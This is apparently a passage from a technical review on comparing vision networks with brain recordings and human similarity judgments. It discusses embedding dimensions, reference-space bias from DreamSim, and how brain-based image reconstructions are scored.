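A 35-dimension version of the embedding predicted 63.97 percent of held-out choices, compared with 64.12 percent for the 66-dimension version. The smaller version's accuracy is 89 percent of the way from chance to the rate at which people agree with each other. Its similarities correlated at 0.90 with separate ratings of 48 objects. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the fitting method, so neither 66 nor 35 can be taken as a count of the properties people use.

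Such dimensions address the problem of overall scores differently from Kamitani's approach. If a brain area responds more similarly to a dog and a cow than to a dog and a car, the reason could be that the dog and cow are both animals, both natural or similar in size. Representational similarity analysis tests each explanation against all the similarities at once, so the other properties act as noise. Mahner and colleagues first split the similarities into dimensions, then test each explanation against the matching one. In simulations, their method detected real properties at much higher noise levels than representational similarity analysis did, especially properties that contributed little to the overall similarity. The advantage may be smaller on real recordings, because the simulated data had the additive structure that the method assumes and the researchers gave the method the correct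 number of dimensions.

They also applied the method to monkey and human brain recordings and to CLIP, but it learns a separate set of dimensions from each. Comparing a brain with a network then requires matching the two sets, and a dimension that appears in only one could reflect a real difference or just how the fit divided the data into dimensions. Kamitani avoids this problem by fixing the reference space beforehand.

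The study of 162 vision models by Mahner and colleagues represents each dimension as a list of numbers, one for every photograph in a shared set, so researchers can directly compare dimensions from different networks. The study uses human choices only to test these dimensions, not to build them. It also tests them against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that saw the same photographs. This area, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys, roughly corresponds to parts of higher visual cortex in people.

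Networks whose dimensions recurred more often in other networks predicted the monkeys' neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.76 after the researchers controlled for how closely each network's dimensions followed object categories, so the tendency of common dimensions to follow categories does not fully explain the link. The same control lowered the correlation for human odd-one-out choices from 0.76 to 0.58, so category accounts for more of the link with people's choices than of the link with the monkeys' neurons.

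For the nine models that the study compared before and after AligNet training, the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses in the monkeys rose from 0.352 to 0.404. This comparison is the closest so far to a direct test of whether human judgments make a network more brain-like, because it predicts brain responses from the same backbones with and without the training. However, the predictions used only the 50 dimensions extracted from each model, so the training may have moved useful information into those dimensions without adding any to the model. AligNet also teaches high-level similarity, so the result doesn't carry over to DreamSim.

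THINGS-based spaces mostly describe what an object is. Among the tenth of model dimensions that recurred most often, about 78 percent of the variation was between object categories. In the least common tenth, about 71 percent was within categories, which includes differences in colour, texture and viewpoint. A reference space fitted to THINGS choices has one photograph per object, so it can't represent these differences. DreamSim captures them, but it captures material and use less well than captions do. Comparing a brain with a network could therefore give different results with each reference space, and both results could be right.

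The axes of a comparison space can also come from brain recordings. *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 45 networks by a list of scores, one per brain region, for how well the network predicts fMRI activity there. Vision, audio and language models formed separate clusters, with an average cosine distance of 0.060 between clusters and 0.0004 within them. The recordings came from three datasets, one each for video, spoken stories and an audiobook. If each type of model was scored on its own dataset, as seems likely, some of the separation could come from differences between the experiments. The small distances within clusters also suggest that this space would not distinguish well between a self-supervised vision model and a human-aligned one.

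### When the reference space is related to the networks

A reference space made from neural networks can bias comparisons toward networks that resemble it. Suppose a researcher uses DreamSim to test whether DINO or MAE is closer to the brain. DreamSim contains an adapted DINO, so a linear model can predict DINO's activations from it very accurately, but MAE's less accurately. The poorer fit adds error to the routes for MAE and raises its score, so DINO would appear more brain-like partly because DreamSim was built from it. Shuffling the pairs wouldn't correct this, since it only adjusts for the overall size of the changes.

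Whatever network is being compared, if two photographs have the same embedding in the reference space, Δ is zero and both routes predict no change. The brain and the network could then respond to the difference between the photographs in opposite ways without affecting the score. A space built from networks is most likely to miss differences that networks generally ignore but people notice, which are the ones a comparison with the brain should find.

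Kamitani's results show little sign of a bias towards networks similar to DreamSim's backbones. The vision transformer in that study is closest in design to those backbones, so such a bias should have given it the best score. It scored 0.59, slightly worse than AlexNet and ResNet-50 at 0.58, and DreamSim predicted AlexNet's activations better than those of the other two networks. All three networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and none is a component of DreamSim. The risk of bias would be greater in a study that compared DINO or CLIP with other networks, because DreamSim includes both as backbones.

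The same concern arises when researchers use DreamSim to score images reconstructed from brain activity. In *Dynadiff*, Careil, Benchetrit and King (2025) trained an image generator to reproduce a photograph from the fMRI response of the person looking at it. Four people had each seen about 10,000 photographs three times, and the researchers scored reconstructions from single viewings of 1,000 test photographs. The average DreamSim distance between photograph and reconstruction, multiplied by 100, was 52.5, compared with 56.3 for MindEye2, the best earlier system.

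Dynadiff's generator normally takes CLIP embeddings as input, and Careil and colleagues trained a new module to supply the equivalent from brain activity. DreamSim also contains an adapted CLIP, so a reconstruction that keeps what CLIP encodes and loses what CLIP ignores may score higher on DreamSim than it would with human judges. Any such advantage would partly cancel out in the ranking, because at least three of the four earlier systems also use generators that work from CLIP embeddings. Dynadiff also ranked first on measures based on networks with no connection to CLIP, including a self-supervised one, and on a comparison of which objects appeared where. Earlier systems did slightly better on two pixel-based measures.

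The distance of 52.5 is harder to interpret by itself. DreamSim's training included no examples of a photograph next to a generated copy, and a drop of 3.8 points could be obvious to a viewer or barely noticeable. Asking people which of two reconstructions is closer to the photograph would settle this and also test the metric.

Separately collected human judgments are the best protection against this kind of circularity. Chong and colleagues trained their brain models towards DreamSim's similarities but checked the result against each person's own arrangement of photographs, so an error in DreamSim would have lowered the score instead of raising it. A reference space fitted directly to the THINGS choices has the same protection, as long as the experiment uses the 1,854 photographs that people judged. Placing a new photograph in that space requires predicting its dimensions from a network's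 embedding, and the choice of network can again favour related networks.
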